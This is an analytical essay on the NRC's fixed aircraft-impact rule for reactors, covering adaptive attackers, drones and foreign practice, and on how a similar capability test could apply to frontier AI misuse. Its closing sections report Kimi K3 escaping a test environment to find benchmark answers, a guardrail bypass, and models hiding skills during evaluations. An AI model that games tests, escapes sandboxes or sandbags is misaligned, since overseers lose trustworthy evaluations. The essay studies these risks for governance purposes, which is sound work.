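The rule's spent fuel test is also written for fuel stored in a pool. If spent fuel is stored dry in canisters, there is no pool to keep intact, so the designer would have to show that the canisters stay cool after the crash. Sodium coolant burns in air and reacts violently with water, a danger the criteria do not mention. A design could pass the reactor test by keeping the core cooled, even if a sodium fire damaged other parts of the plant.

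In April 2026 the NRC predicted higher costs but gave no figures for NuScale or for any sodium, gas or salt reactor. NuScale has now done the assessment for two versions of a small reactor with passive cooling, so its spending records would be a good starting point for an estimate.

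## Whether one fixed attack can stand for an adversary who adapts

Designers of new reactors must analyze the aircraft crash that the NRC specifies, but attackers can choose another method, and may do so if they learn that new plants can withstand an airliner. How much the aircraft impact rule helps therefore depends partly on whether a plant that can survive a crash is also better protected against other attacks.

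### Why the NRC froze the crash

The NRC said the assumed crash would "not be linked to threat assessments" or to new aircraft, on the grounds that the rule only added protection against a beyond-design-basis event. This explains why the agency did not feel obliged to update the figures, but not why old figures would still make a good test.

A better reason to keep the specified crash fixed is the cost of changing finished plants. If the NRC updated the crash to match the airline fleet, owners might have to thicken the walls around working reactors whenever airlines began to fly heavier aircraft. With a fixed crash, a company can finish a plant knowing that the test will probably stay the same.

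The disadvantage is that the figures can become very old. A plant that opened in 2035 and ran for 60 years would close in 2095, 86 years after the NRC issued the rule in 2009. In 1923, 86 years before the rule, there were no jet airliners. The public wording refers only to large commercial aircraft used for long-distance flights, so it could eventually describe aircraft quite unlike the one behind the secret figures.

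The Commission can approve new figures, but the 2009 rule set no date for reviewing them. The argument about refits applies only to plants whose design is finished, so the NRC could update the assumed crash for companies that have not started a design and keep the old figures for everyone else. Plants of different ages would then differ in strength, as they already do because the rule exempts older ones.

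### When attackers choose the easier method

Suppose attackers have two methods, A and B, which succeed with chances of 0.6 and 0.3. The designer hardens the plant against A, which cuts A's chance to 0.05 and leaves B's alone. If attackers split evenly between the methods whatever the designer does, the average chance of success is

before: (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45

after: (0.05 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.175

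If the attackers pick the method more likely to work, their chance of success is the larger of the two numbers, and it falls from 0.6 to 0.3. All the numbers here are invented. The table adds two further steps the designer might take.

| Protection | Attackers split evenly | Attackers pick the better method |
|---|---|---|
| None (A 0.6, B 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Hardened against A (A 0.05, B 0.3) | 0.175 | 0.30 |
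| Perfect against A (A 0, B 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Hardened against A, with half of B's chance removed too (A 0.05, B 0.15) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Hardening still halves adaptive attackers' chance of success, but all of that gain comes from lowering A to 0.3, the level of B. The money spent on lowering A from 0.3 to 0.05 adds no protection against them, and neither would making A impossible. A designer who looked only at A would mistake a twofold improvement for a twelvefold one.

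A defense of the rule depends on the last row, which assumes that the walls and cable routes that stop A also halve the chance of B. Under that assumption, the overall chance falls by three-quarters even when attackers adapt.

The example assumes that both attacks do equal harm. Suppose instead that a successful A does ten times as much harm as a successful B. Before hardening, A's expected harm is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units and B's is 0.3. Afterwards A's is 0.5, still more than B's, so an attacker who wants to do the most harm stays with A, and expected harm falls by 92%. More hardening keeps helping until A's chance of success reaches 0.03, where its expected harm equals B's. It therefore makes sense to protect first against the most destructive attack, even if attackers can switch. Outsiders cannot check whether an airliner crash is that attack.

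Switching may also be hard. Suppose B needs skills or materials that half of the would-be attackers lack, and that half gives up. Then of every 100 people who would have tried A, 50 try B and 15 succeed, compared with 60 successes before. Attackers can also respond only to protection they know about. The rule is public but the crash figures are secret, so attackers can know that new plants are tougher without knowing by how much.

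Some evidence suggests that attackers weigh defenses. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they thought the airspace around it was protected. It was not, but the belief seems to have helped protect the plant. This is a single plot, and it concerns the choice of target more than the choice of method. Still, it makes the even split in the first column look like the less realistic assumption.

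### How general the protection is

Defenders of a fixed crash can reply that protections designed for it also work against other threats. This is most true of separation. If two sets of cooling equipment are in different buildings, one should survive whatever destroys the other, whether that is an aircraft, an ordinary fire or an explosion. Duplicate equipment also helps, as long as nothing disables both copies together. A thick wall is less general because it protects only against attacks that come from outside and strike that wall.

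The NRC made a version of this argument in 2009, when it wrote that the aircraft rule and the rule on large fires and explosions would together strengthen a plant against those hazards, "whether caused by an aircraft impact or other event". Much of that broader protection comes from the second rule, which mainly concerns how staff respond rather than how strong the building is.

The security assessment that NRC staff proposed in 2006 would have tested designs more broadly. In 2009 the agency called the proposal duplicative, partly because companies were submitting security assessments voluntarily. Those assessments may well be thorough, but a company can stop doing them.

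Protection against one hazard does not always protect against another. The AP1000's new wall, designed to withstand an aircraft impact, raised doubts about how it would perform in earthquakes and storms, and separate rules on those hazards required Westinghouse to address them. No similar rule requires designers to check a wall against an attack that nobody has specified.

A rare real example is the May 2026 drone strike on the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. The drone started a fire in a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and one of the four reactors lost its outside electricity supply. Emergency diesel generators took over. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. A six-person mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied the case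 for eight days and praised how quickly the operators restored the outside supply. It also recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security better.

Barakah's reactors are APR1400s, the South Korean design whose American version went through an aircraft impact assessment. But we can learn little from the strike about resistance to aircraft, since the drone did not hit a reactor building. The plant coped because it had backup generators, which nuclear plants need anyway for storms and grid failures. Its response is good evidence for ordinary redundancy and supports NuScale's choice to assume no outside electricity in its aircraft assessment.

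So the overlap is real, but the aircraft assessments don't show how large it is, because they report only whether a design survives the specified crash. In the example, they show how far A has fallen but give no information about B.

### Reference crashes in other countries

Germany went further than most countries by requiring every new plant to withstand the same aircraft crash, regardless of air traffic near the site. The requirement grew out of the German air force's loss of many jets in accidents. The Reactor Safety Commission's 1981 guidelines specify the impact force of a Phantom fighter weighing about 20 tonnes and flying at 215 metres per second, with a peak of 110 meganewtons. The authorities thought the risk was too low to count the crash as a design basis accident, but they still specified the load. The NRC took a similar approach in 2009.

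The German case also shows how a reference event can become outdated. The air force retired the Phantom in 2013, ten years before the last German power reactors closed. The load remained useful, because a wall that stops a fighter will stop many other things. But after September 2001 the authorities had to ask what an airliner would do to plants that designers had checked against a much smaller aircraft carrying less fuel.

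Finland's regulations explicitly require designers of new plants to take into account the crash of a large commercial aircraft. The regulator treats it as a design extension condition, the usual European term for an event just beyond the design basis. France screens accidental crashes by frequency under a 1980 safety rule, with a target of about 10⁻⁷ per year for each class of aircraft. For its newest reactor type, the EPR, it also specified a military jet, and it keeps the details of the airliner case secret. In Britain, the regulator expects operators to work out how often aircraft will crash on a site, and it treats man-made hazards as design basis events if their frequency is at least about 10⁻⁵ per year. It examines deliberate crashes separately, as a security matter.

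IAEA guidance on choosing sites treats accidents much as the NRC does, screening them first by distance and then by a probability of around 10⁻⁷ per year. For deliberate attacks, the IAEA advises each government to define the threat its plants must face.

| Country or body | How it selects the crash | Is the crash a design basis event? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accidents by frequency; airliner attack specified | Accidents, if frequent enough; the attack, no |
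| Germany | Military jet specified for all later plants | No |
| Finland | Large airliner specified for new plants | No, a design extension condition |
| France | Accidents by frequency; military jet specified for the EPR | Yes for both; the airliner case is handled separately |
| Britain | Accidents by frequency; attacks through security assessment | Accidents, if frequent enough; attacks, no |
| IAEA guidance | Accidents by frequency; attacks left to each government | Accidents, if frequent enough |

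When the countries in the table consider a deliberate airliner crash, they all either specify it or leave it to security specialists, and none tries to calculate how often it will happen. They differ more on what the plant must achieve. In 2013 the association of western European regulators said that such a crash should not melt the core of a new reactor, but the American rule allows the core to melt if the containment stays intact.

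None of this solves the problem of attackers who adapt. A small dense jet and a large airliner full of fuel test a wall in different ways, so using both as reference aircraft probably covers more cases than using one, but each scenario is still a single crash.

### How the NRC revises the design basis threat

The NRC already has a way to keep up with attackers' methods, but it uses it for guards and not for buildings. The design basis threat, its description of the attackers whom a plant's guards must defeat, has been in its regulations since 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Nuclear Power Plants* explains how the agency decides whether to add a new tactic:

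1. Staff routinely screen intelligence reports.
2. If something looks important, they study it in more depth and tell the Commission.
3. They ask other agencies in the intelligence community for information.
4. They analyse how attackers could use the tactic against American nuclear sites.
5. If the Commission tells them to continue, they collect the views of industry and others, and the Commission decides.

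The process does not estimate how often attacks will occur, so a regulator can update a threat without returning to attack frequencies. Regulators therefore have an option besides keeping the event fixed or estimating an attack rate.

Revising the assumed threat more often than the assumed crash makes sense because an owner can retrain guards, move a checkpoint or buy new sensors within months, whereas a wall has to last as long as the plant. But revisions have been slow. The NRC added vehicle bombs only after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and Congress ordered the 2007 revision.

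Guards also face a test that is harder to prepare for than a fixed crash, because people play the attackers. According to Lyman, the NRC used intelligence to choose the scenarios for its exercises in the 1990s, and contractors from the special forces helped. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27, the mock attackers simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Plants do much better today, with about 5% to 10% failing each year. Engineers cannot run an exercise like this with an airliner, but they could ask a separate team to look for the attack that a new design handles worst, which the aircraft rule does not require.

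Because the NRC can revise its security tests, it can also relax them. Lyman objects that in April 2026 the commissioners agreed to replace NRC-run exercises by 2028 with exercises that owners run while the agency observes. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a security rule that would keep the design basis threat but drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. The rule would also let owners rely on the police to respond to an attack, which the agency has until now read its rules as forbidding (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). The NRC argues that security programs are mature and that owners need flexibility. This may be right, but the agency does not give a lower threat as a reason for the changes.

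The design basis threat may also change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026) announced a July meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute about changes under Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to reduce unnecessary security burdens. The agency closed the meeting to protect sensitive information. Someone who distrusts this process might prefer a fixed crash scenario because it cannot be weakened gradually.

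One test in the June proposal comes closer to dealing with attackers who adapt. A target set is a group of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause serious damage. An owner who shows that attackers could not disable any target set, even with no guards or operators to stop them, would face lighter rules for screening staff. The analyst starts from what the plant must not lose, so the result covers many methods of attack at once. Lochbaum and Lyman's zone test for aircraft was similar. But the new test considers only attackers within the design basis threat, which excludes aircraft.

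### Drones as a test of the frozen crash

Drones were not a serious concern when the NRC chose its crash, so they offer a fair test of whether that choice has aged.

The NRC took drones through the process above. Its staff finished the second step in November 2017 and the third in September 2018, and then concluded that neither power plants nor the most sensitive fuel facilities had "any risk-significant vulnerabilities" that drones could exploit for sabotage or theft. The staff stopped before the fifth step, so the Commission did not decide whether to add drones to the threat. The full analysis is classified.

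Part of the reasoning used one threat to stand in for another. The staff decided that attackers who filmed a plant from a drone would learn no more than a knowledgeable insider could tell them. The design basis threat already included such an insider, so plants were protected against attackers who knew that much. A reference event should work this way, and the argument is convincing because the staff compared the two cases directly. Nobody routinely makes such a comparison for the airliner.

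Lyman said at the time, in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the decision "ignores the wide spectrum of threats" from drones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* argued that plants' security measures are designed only for attackers on the ground. The industry disagreed, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *4 Reasons Why U.S. Nuclear Power Plants Are Safe from Drones* described plants as very well protected against aircraft, "especially small drones", by several overlapping layers. These claims are partly about different things, since a building can be strong enough to withstand a small drone even if the guards outside have no good way to counter one.

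Sightings have increased since then. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports of drones over or near 28 nuclear sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026. The agency lists all of them as unresolved, and none of the records identifies an operator.

These numbers are limited evidence about attacks. About half of the reports date from eight weeks in the winter of 2024–25, which could mean more drones or more people looking for them. Most came after dark. In one case an air traffic control tower confirmed a drone on radar, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's table also includes a report from Three Mile Island in February 2026 in which neither the site's guards nor the state police could find the drone that a contractor had seen. The NRC has required such reports only since 2024, so there is no earlier count to compare them with. Nobody has said that any of the drones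 was armed, and in slides from 2024 the NRC said it knew of no specific, credible drone threat to American plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public position still relies on built-in protection working against many kinds of threat. Its *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) calls plants "robust, hardened structures" that can withstand hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes, and notes that guards have no authority to shoot drones down. As with airliners, the plant relies on its structure, and interception is left to others. In the Barakah case, the Emirati defense ministry said that two of the three drones that entered the country had been intercepted.

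The rule's fixed crash scenario is probably still a good test of walls, because an airliner is so much heavier than a small drone that a building that survives an airliner should also survive a drone's impact. It now works less well as a model of how an attack unfolds. The rule has designers consider one aircraft hitting one place at a time, but separating safety equipment gives less protection if an attack can affect several places at once. Beyond Nuclear and Pilgrim Watch raised this problem in 2007, and cheap drones make it harder to dismiss.

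Drones also weaken the NRC's 2026 argument from better aviation security, because locked cockpit doors don't stop drones. If attackers adapt, better airline security, like hardening plants against airliners, shifts part of the danger to other kinds of attack. The airliner test may then matter less than it did in 2009 without the plants being much safer from attack overall.

That would be a reason for the NRC to reconsider which attack it specifies. If the NRC extends the rule, it could use each review under the sunset clause to decide whether an airliner is still the right test for designs not yet begun.

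## What the same method would ask of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers face a problem similar to the NRC's, because someone may deliberately misuse a model and nobody can say how often people will try.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern weapons, treaties and the early atomic age, but a newer group looks at safety regulation. One proposal in that group would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below set thresholds.

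*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licenses for deploying the riskiest models, and possibly for developing them, since someone could steal a model before release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cited the NRC among the regulators that set or recommend limits on risk, but warned that estimates of AI risk are very uncertain. RAND studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, for ideas on protecting frontier AI.

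Hatz does not mention the aircraft impact rule, and no work on AI governance appears to cite it. The comparison below is therefore new, and no regulator or developer has endorsed it.

### Translating the rule

The aircraft rule is a capability requirement, meaning that a system must keep stated functions after a stated event, regardless of how likely the event is. The name is awkward for AI, where "capabilities" are the things a model can do. Many AI developers use capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model needs safeguards. A capability requirement tests whether those safeguards work.

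| Aircraft impact rule | Counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| The NRC specifies an airliner crash | A regulator specifies a misuse attempt |
| The core stays cooled or the containment stays intact | The model cannot give decisive help, or the developer's controls keep that help from the attacker |
| Designers cannot rely solely on operators | Developers cannot rely solely on monitoring staff |
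| Inspectors can see the assessment, and the crash figures are secret | Inspectors can see the assessment, and the test tasks are secret |

To take an invented example, the regulator might describe an attacker with a computing degree but no experience of breaking into systems. The attacker has four weeks, $10,000 and the same access as any paying customer, and tries to break into a replica hospital records system that the testers have built. The developer would have to assume that the attempt happens and could not argue that such people are rare.

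Choosing the attacker would still require a judgement about what is plausible, as choosing an airliner did. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports one such judgement, from meetings at which nuclear security experts and AI developers discussed attacks on nuclear sites. The participants expected models to help mainly with choosing a weak target and planning, since an attacker would probably still have to get inside the most dangerous sites. A regulator could use that judgement to design a test without knowing how often anyone plans an attack.

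The regulator would also have to define decisive help. Testers could give the same task to two matched groups, only one with access to the model, and compare how many people succeed. Such a trial cannot show that the model gives no help. If none of 40 people with the model succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so its pass mark, unlike the aircraft rule's, would need a number, such as attackers succeeding in at most 5% of attempts. That number would limit only the chance of harm once an attempt is under way, so the regulator would still not need to estimate how often people attempt attacks.

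The AI counterpart of a plant operator is an employee who reviews suspicious activity and closes accounts. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more like moving a cable or thickening a wall. Teaching a model to refuse requests falls in between, because the refusals are part of the model but the underlying skill remains. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers got past the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable model and exposed the hacking skills of the company's Mythos model. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on both.

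Besides regulating design, the NRC requires plans for losing large areas of a plant to fires or explosions. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how organizations would coordinate a response if prevention failed. If so, developers may have as much to learn from the NRC's rule on fires and explosions as from the aircraft rule.

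An AI regulator would have to keep its test tasks secret from developers as well as attackers. The NRC gives its crash figures to designers, who can use them to build a stronger plant, but an AI developer who had the test tasks could train a model to fail or refuse those particular tasks without making it safer in general. The regulator could still publish the type of attacker and the pass mark.

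Keeping details secret may also be getting harder. The experts Lackner and Kara consulted warned that frontier models might help an adversary fill in redactions in public documents about nuclear plants. That warning is relevant to the NRC's crash figures and to any AI assessment that a regulator publishes in part.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to focusing narrowly on models, because some dangers come from a developer's other activities. For example, an employee might sabotage an internal safety system even if the company had designed its model well. Nuclear regulators don't rely on a design test alone, and such dangers are a good reason not to do so with AI.

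A legislature would also have to decide whether to make the test part of the legal minimum. The NRC treated its aircraft rule as a safety enhancement instead, which exposed the rule to repeal on grounds of cost.

### What developers do now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes scenarios for each serious risk, evaluates the model and estimates the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

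The scenarios resemble the NRC's assumed crash, but each developer writes its own. The analysis also includes likelihood, because the AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The developer then compares its estimates with risk tiers. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these tiers must be measurable, based on what models can do, and set in advance. Setting them in advance stops a developer from relaxing its standard just before a launch. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions.

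The Code comes closer to the aircraft rule in what it lets the regulator inspect. Developers must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage risk, within five business days of confirming them. The law firm BCLP notes that they must also submit a report on each model before placing it on the market. These documents give the regulator plenty to examine, though a description of a test is weaker evidence than the test itself.

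Developers' own frameworks tend to rely on thresholds. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template based mainly on the Code and partly on elements common to these frameworks. It covers risk tiers, safeguards and their effectiveness. A dangerous skill can trigger safeguards without the developer knowing how many people would misuse it, which is similar to the NRC's approach. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) describes one such safeguard, under which only a limited group of testers could use the model's full power. But a duty to have safeguards does not specify an attack they must withstand.

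The nearest thing to a capability requirement is a test in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025. The test used gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI assumed that an adversary would retrain gpt-oss to cause harm, so it retrained the model itself to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level.

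OpenAI's test assumes a misuse attempt, so it does not depend on how many adversaries would try. However, OpenAI chose both the attempt and the standard of comparison, whereas the NRC chooses the aircraft for reactor vendors' assessments.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses applying this tool to AI, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) traces it to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. A safety case for misuse safeguards could argue that a specified attacker will fail, which doesn't require estimating how often attacks will occur. The developer would need that estimate to argue that expected harm stays below some annual limit.

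| Practice | Who specifies the misuse? | What does the developer have to show? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer, in its scenarios | Estimated risk is within limits the developer set in advance |
| Developers' frameworks | The developer, through its thresholds | The model has the safeguards for its level of skill |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | The developer | The altered model is no more dangerous than a chosen comparison |
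| Safety case | Whoever sets its main claim | Either low risk or resistance to a specified attacker |

The EU Code relies most clearly on risk estimates. The frameworks and OpenAI's test rely more on what a model can do, but no outside regulator sets both the event and the pass mark for either of them, the way the NRC did.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a worked example

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become better at hacking as Moonshot trained it further, partly because its general training data included security-related material. Moonshot removed such material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks.

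The company then measured the effect with an in-house test. The model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and has to write a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

This is a built-in measure in the nuclear sense, since it does not depend on staff noticing misuse. The comparison is also unusually good evidence, because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. But the effect was small, as the removal prevented only about a sixth of the rise in the score. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and without the removal the score would have risen by 57.2 points.

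Whether 81% is low enough depends on the pass criterion:

| Criterion | Without the removal (90.5%) | Released model (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores lower than it would have without the removal | Not applicable | Pass |
| Scores no higher than DeepSeek's rival open model (85.7%) | Fail | Pass |
| Scores no higher than Kimi K3 (33.3%) | Fail | Fail |
| Solves at most 5% of the tasks (an invented limit) | Fail | Fail |

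The criterion in the top row is too weak, because a reduction of a tenth of a point would meet it. It resembles the NRC's standard for operator actions, which a design meets if it reduces them at all.

A comparison with DeepSeek's model is more reasonable, because if attackers can already download a better hacking model, another one gives them little extra help. With this comparison, the removal made the difference between failing and passing, on Moonshot's figures. But the limit rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, so every developer could pass while the hacking skill available to the public kept growing.

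Moonshot's principle has a similar weakness. The company does not want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access, so an open model could be more dangerous than a somewhat stronger closed one.

Independent results support Moonshot's claim that it stayed behind the frontier, but they also show how capable frontier models are. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on three simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither model completed the hardest network.

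A figure of 81% clearly fails the aircraft rule's standard. Nobody would approve a wall that an aircraft broke through at 81% of strike locations, even if an earlier design had failed at 90.5% of them.

The double test in the translation makes this stricter for an open model. A company that keeps its weights private could admit that the model has the skill and rely on its controls. Publishing the weights removes those controls, so an open model passes only if the model itself cannot give decisive help.

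The removal would be a sufficient design feature if, for example, a specified attacker who had the weights and could alter the model did no better than the same attacker using tools available on a fixed date. The fixed date would stop the limit from rising with each new release. The regulator would also have to specify the targets and the number of attempts, because both can greatly change the result.

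TechInformed reports that when American and British agencies tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. A regulator that chose only the browser as a target might have concluded that K3 was harmless, although it solved a third of Moonshot's tasks.

On attempts, suppose that each try at a task had the same independent chance of success, p. A score of 81% within three tries would mean

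1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81, so p = 0.425

With five tries, the released model would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the other version solved in three. The true figure is probably lower, because the model may be unable to solve some tasks however many times it tries. Still, a pass mark would mean very little unless it limited the number of tries.

A strict criterion would also have a drawback with no close parallel in reactor design, where a thicker wall does not usually make other buildings harder to protect. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that hacking skills in models help defenders, who outnumber attackers and can fix software before releasing it. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. If Saxe is right, a lower score could leave software less secure overall,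 and a test that measured only the benefit to attackers would not detect this.

### Where reactors and models differ

Engineers can calculate the force of an aircraft crash and check their failure limits against impact tests, but AI developers have no comparable formula for predicting what a model will do when someone tries to misuse it. The Substack writer aashishreddy similarly argues that nuclear insurers had fairly stable designs, physical limits on how reactors could fail, and past incidents to work from, while AI insurers lack all three.

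A defender of the method can reply that reactor designers do not predict everything either, and that NEI has them assume that cables in a fire's path fail. An AI regulator could similarly have testers assume that the model's refusals have failed and examine what protection remains. The American and British agencies did something like this when they tested closed models with safeguards switched off. Such a test does not require predicting how well refusals will work, but it may still miss skills the testers do not know how to bring out.

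**Repeated attempts.** A hijacker can crash an aircraft only once, whereas someone with access to a model can try thousands of times. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts must stay below 5%, the safeguards can fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. The best response is to specify a campaign, with a budget and a time limit, instead of a single attempt. Repeated attempts also give the developer of a closed model more chances to notice an attacker, though that brings back some reliance on monitoring.

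The best argument for keeping the assumed crash fixed is the cost of altering finished plants. That argument is much weaker for AI, because developers release new models often and can test each one against a new attack. An AI regulator could keep the required function fixed and regularly revise its assumptions about the attacker, as the NRC can revise the design basis threat. This would also help when attackers switch methods.

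The revisions would have to be frequent. The EU Code requires developers to review their frameworks at least every 12 months. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter suggested updating it about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. On a two-year cycle, a skill that was rare when the regulator chose its attacker could be freely available long before the next update.

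If the NRC finds a serious fault in a reactor, it can order the owner to shut it down. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This strengthens the case for a test before release, because changing a finished plant is expensive but possible, while no one can change every copy of a published model. The test would need a wider margin than NEI's best estimates provide, since attackers can keep improving their copies for years.

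Unlike a concrete wall, a model might behave differently during a test. A model that could recognize a test and hide a skill would undermine the whole assessment. One model has already interfered with a test in a milder way. Constantin notes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

One reply, limiting the method to misuse by people and dealing with the model's own conduct separately, works only if the model shows its real abilities during the misuse test. A better reply is to treat the model as the knowledgeable insider in the design basis threat. A regulator could assume that the model is trying to get around its controls and require the remaining controls to hold. Nobody would have to estimate how likely the model was to do this, but testers would need a reliable way to measure its capabilities, because a model that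 hid its skills could lead them to choose too weak an insider.
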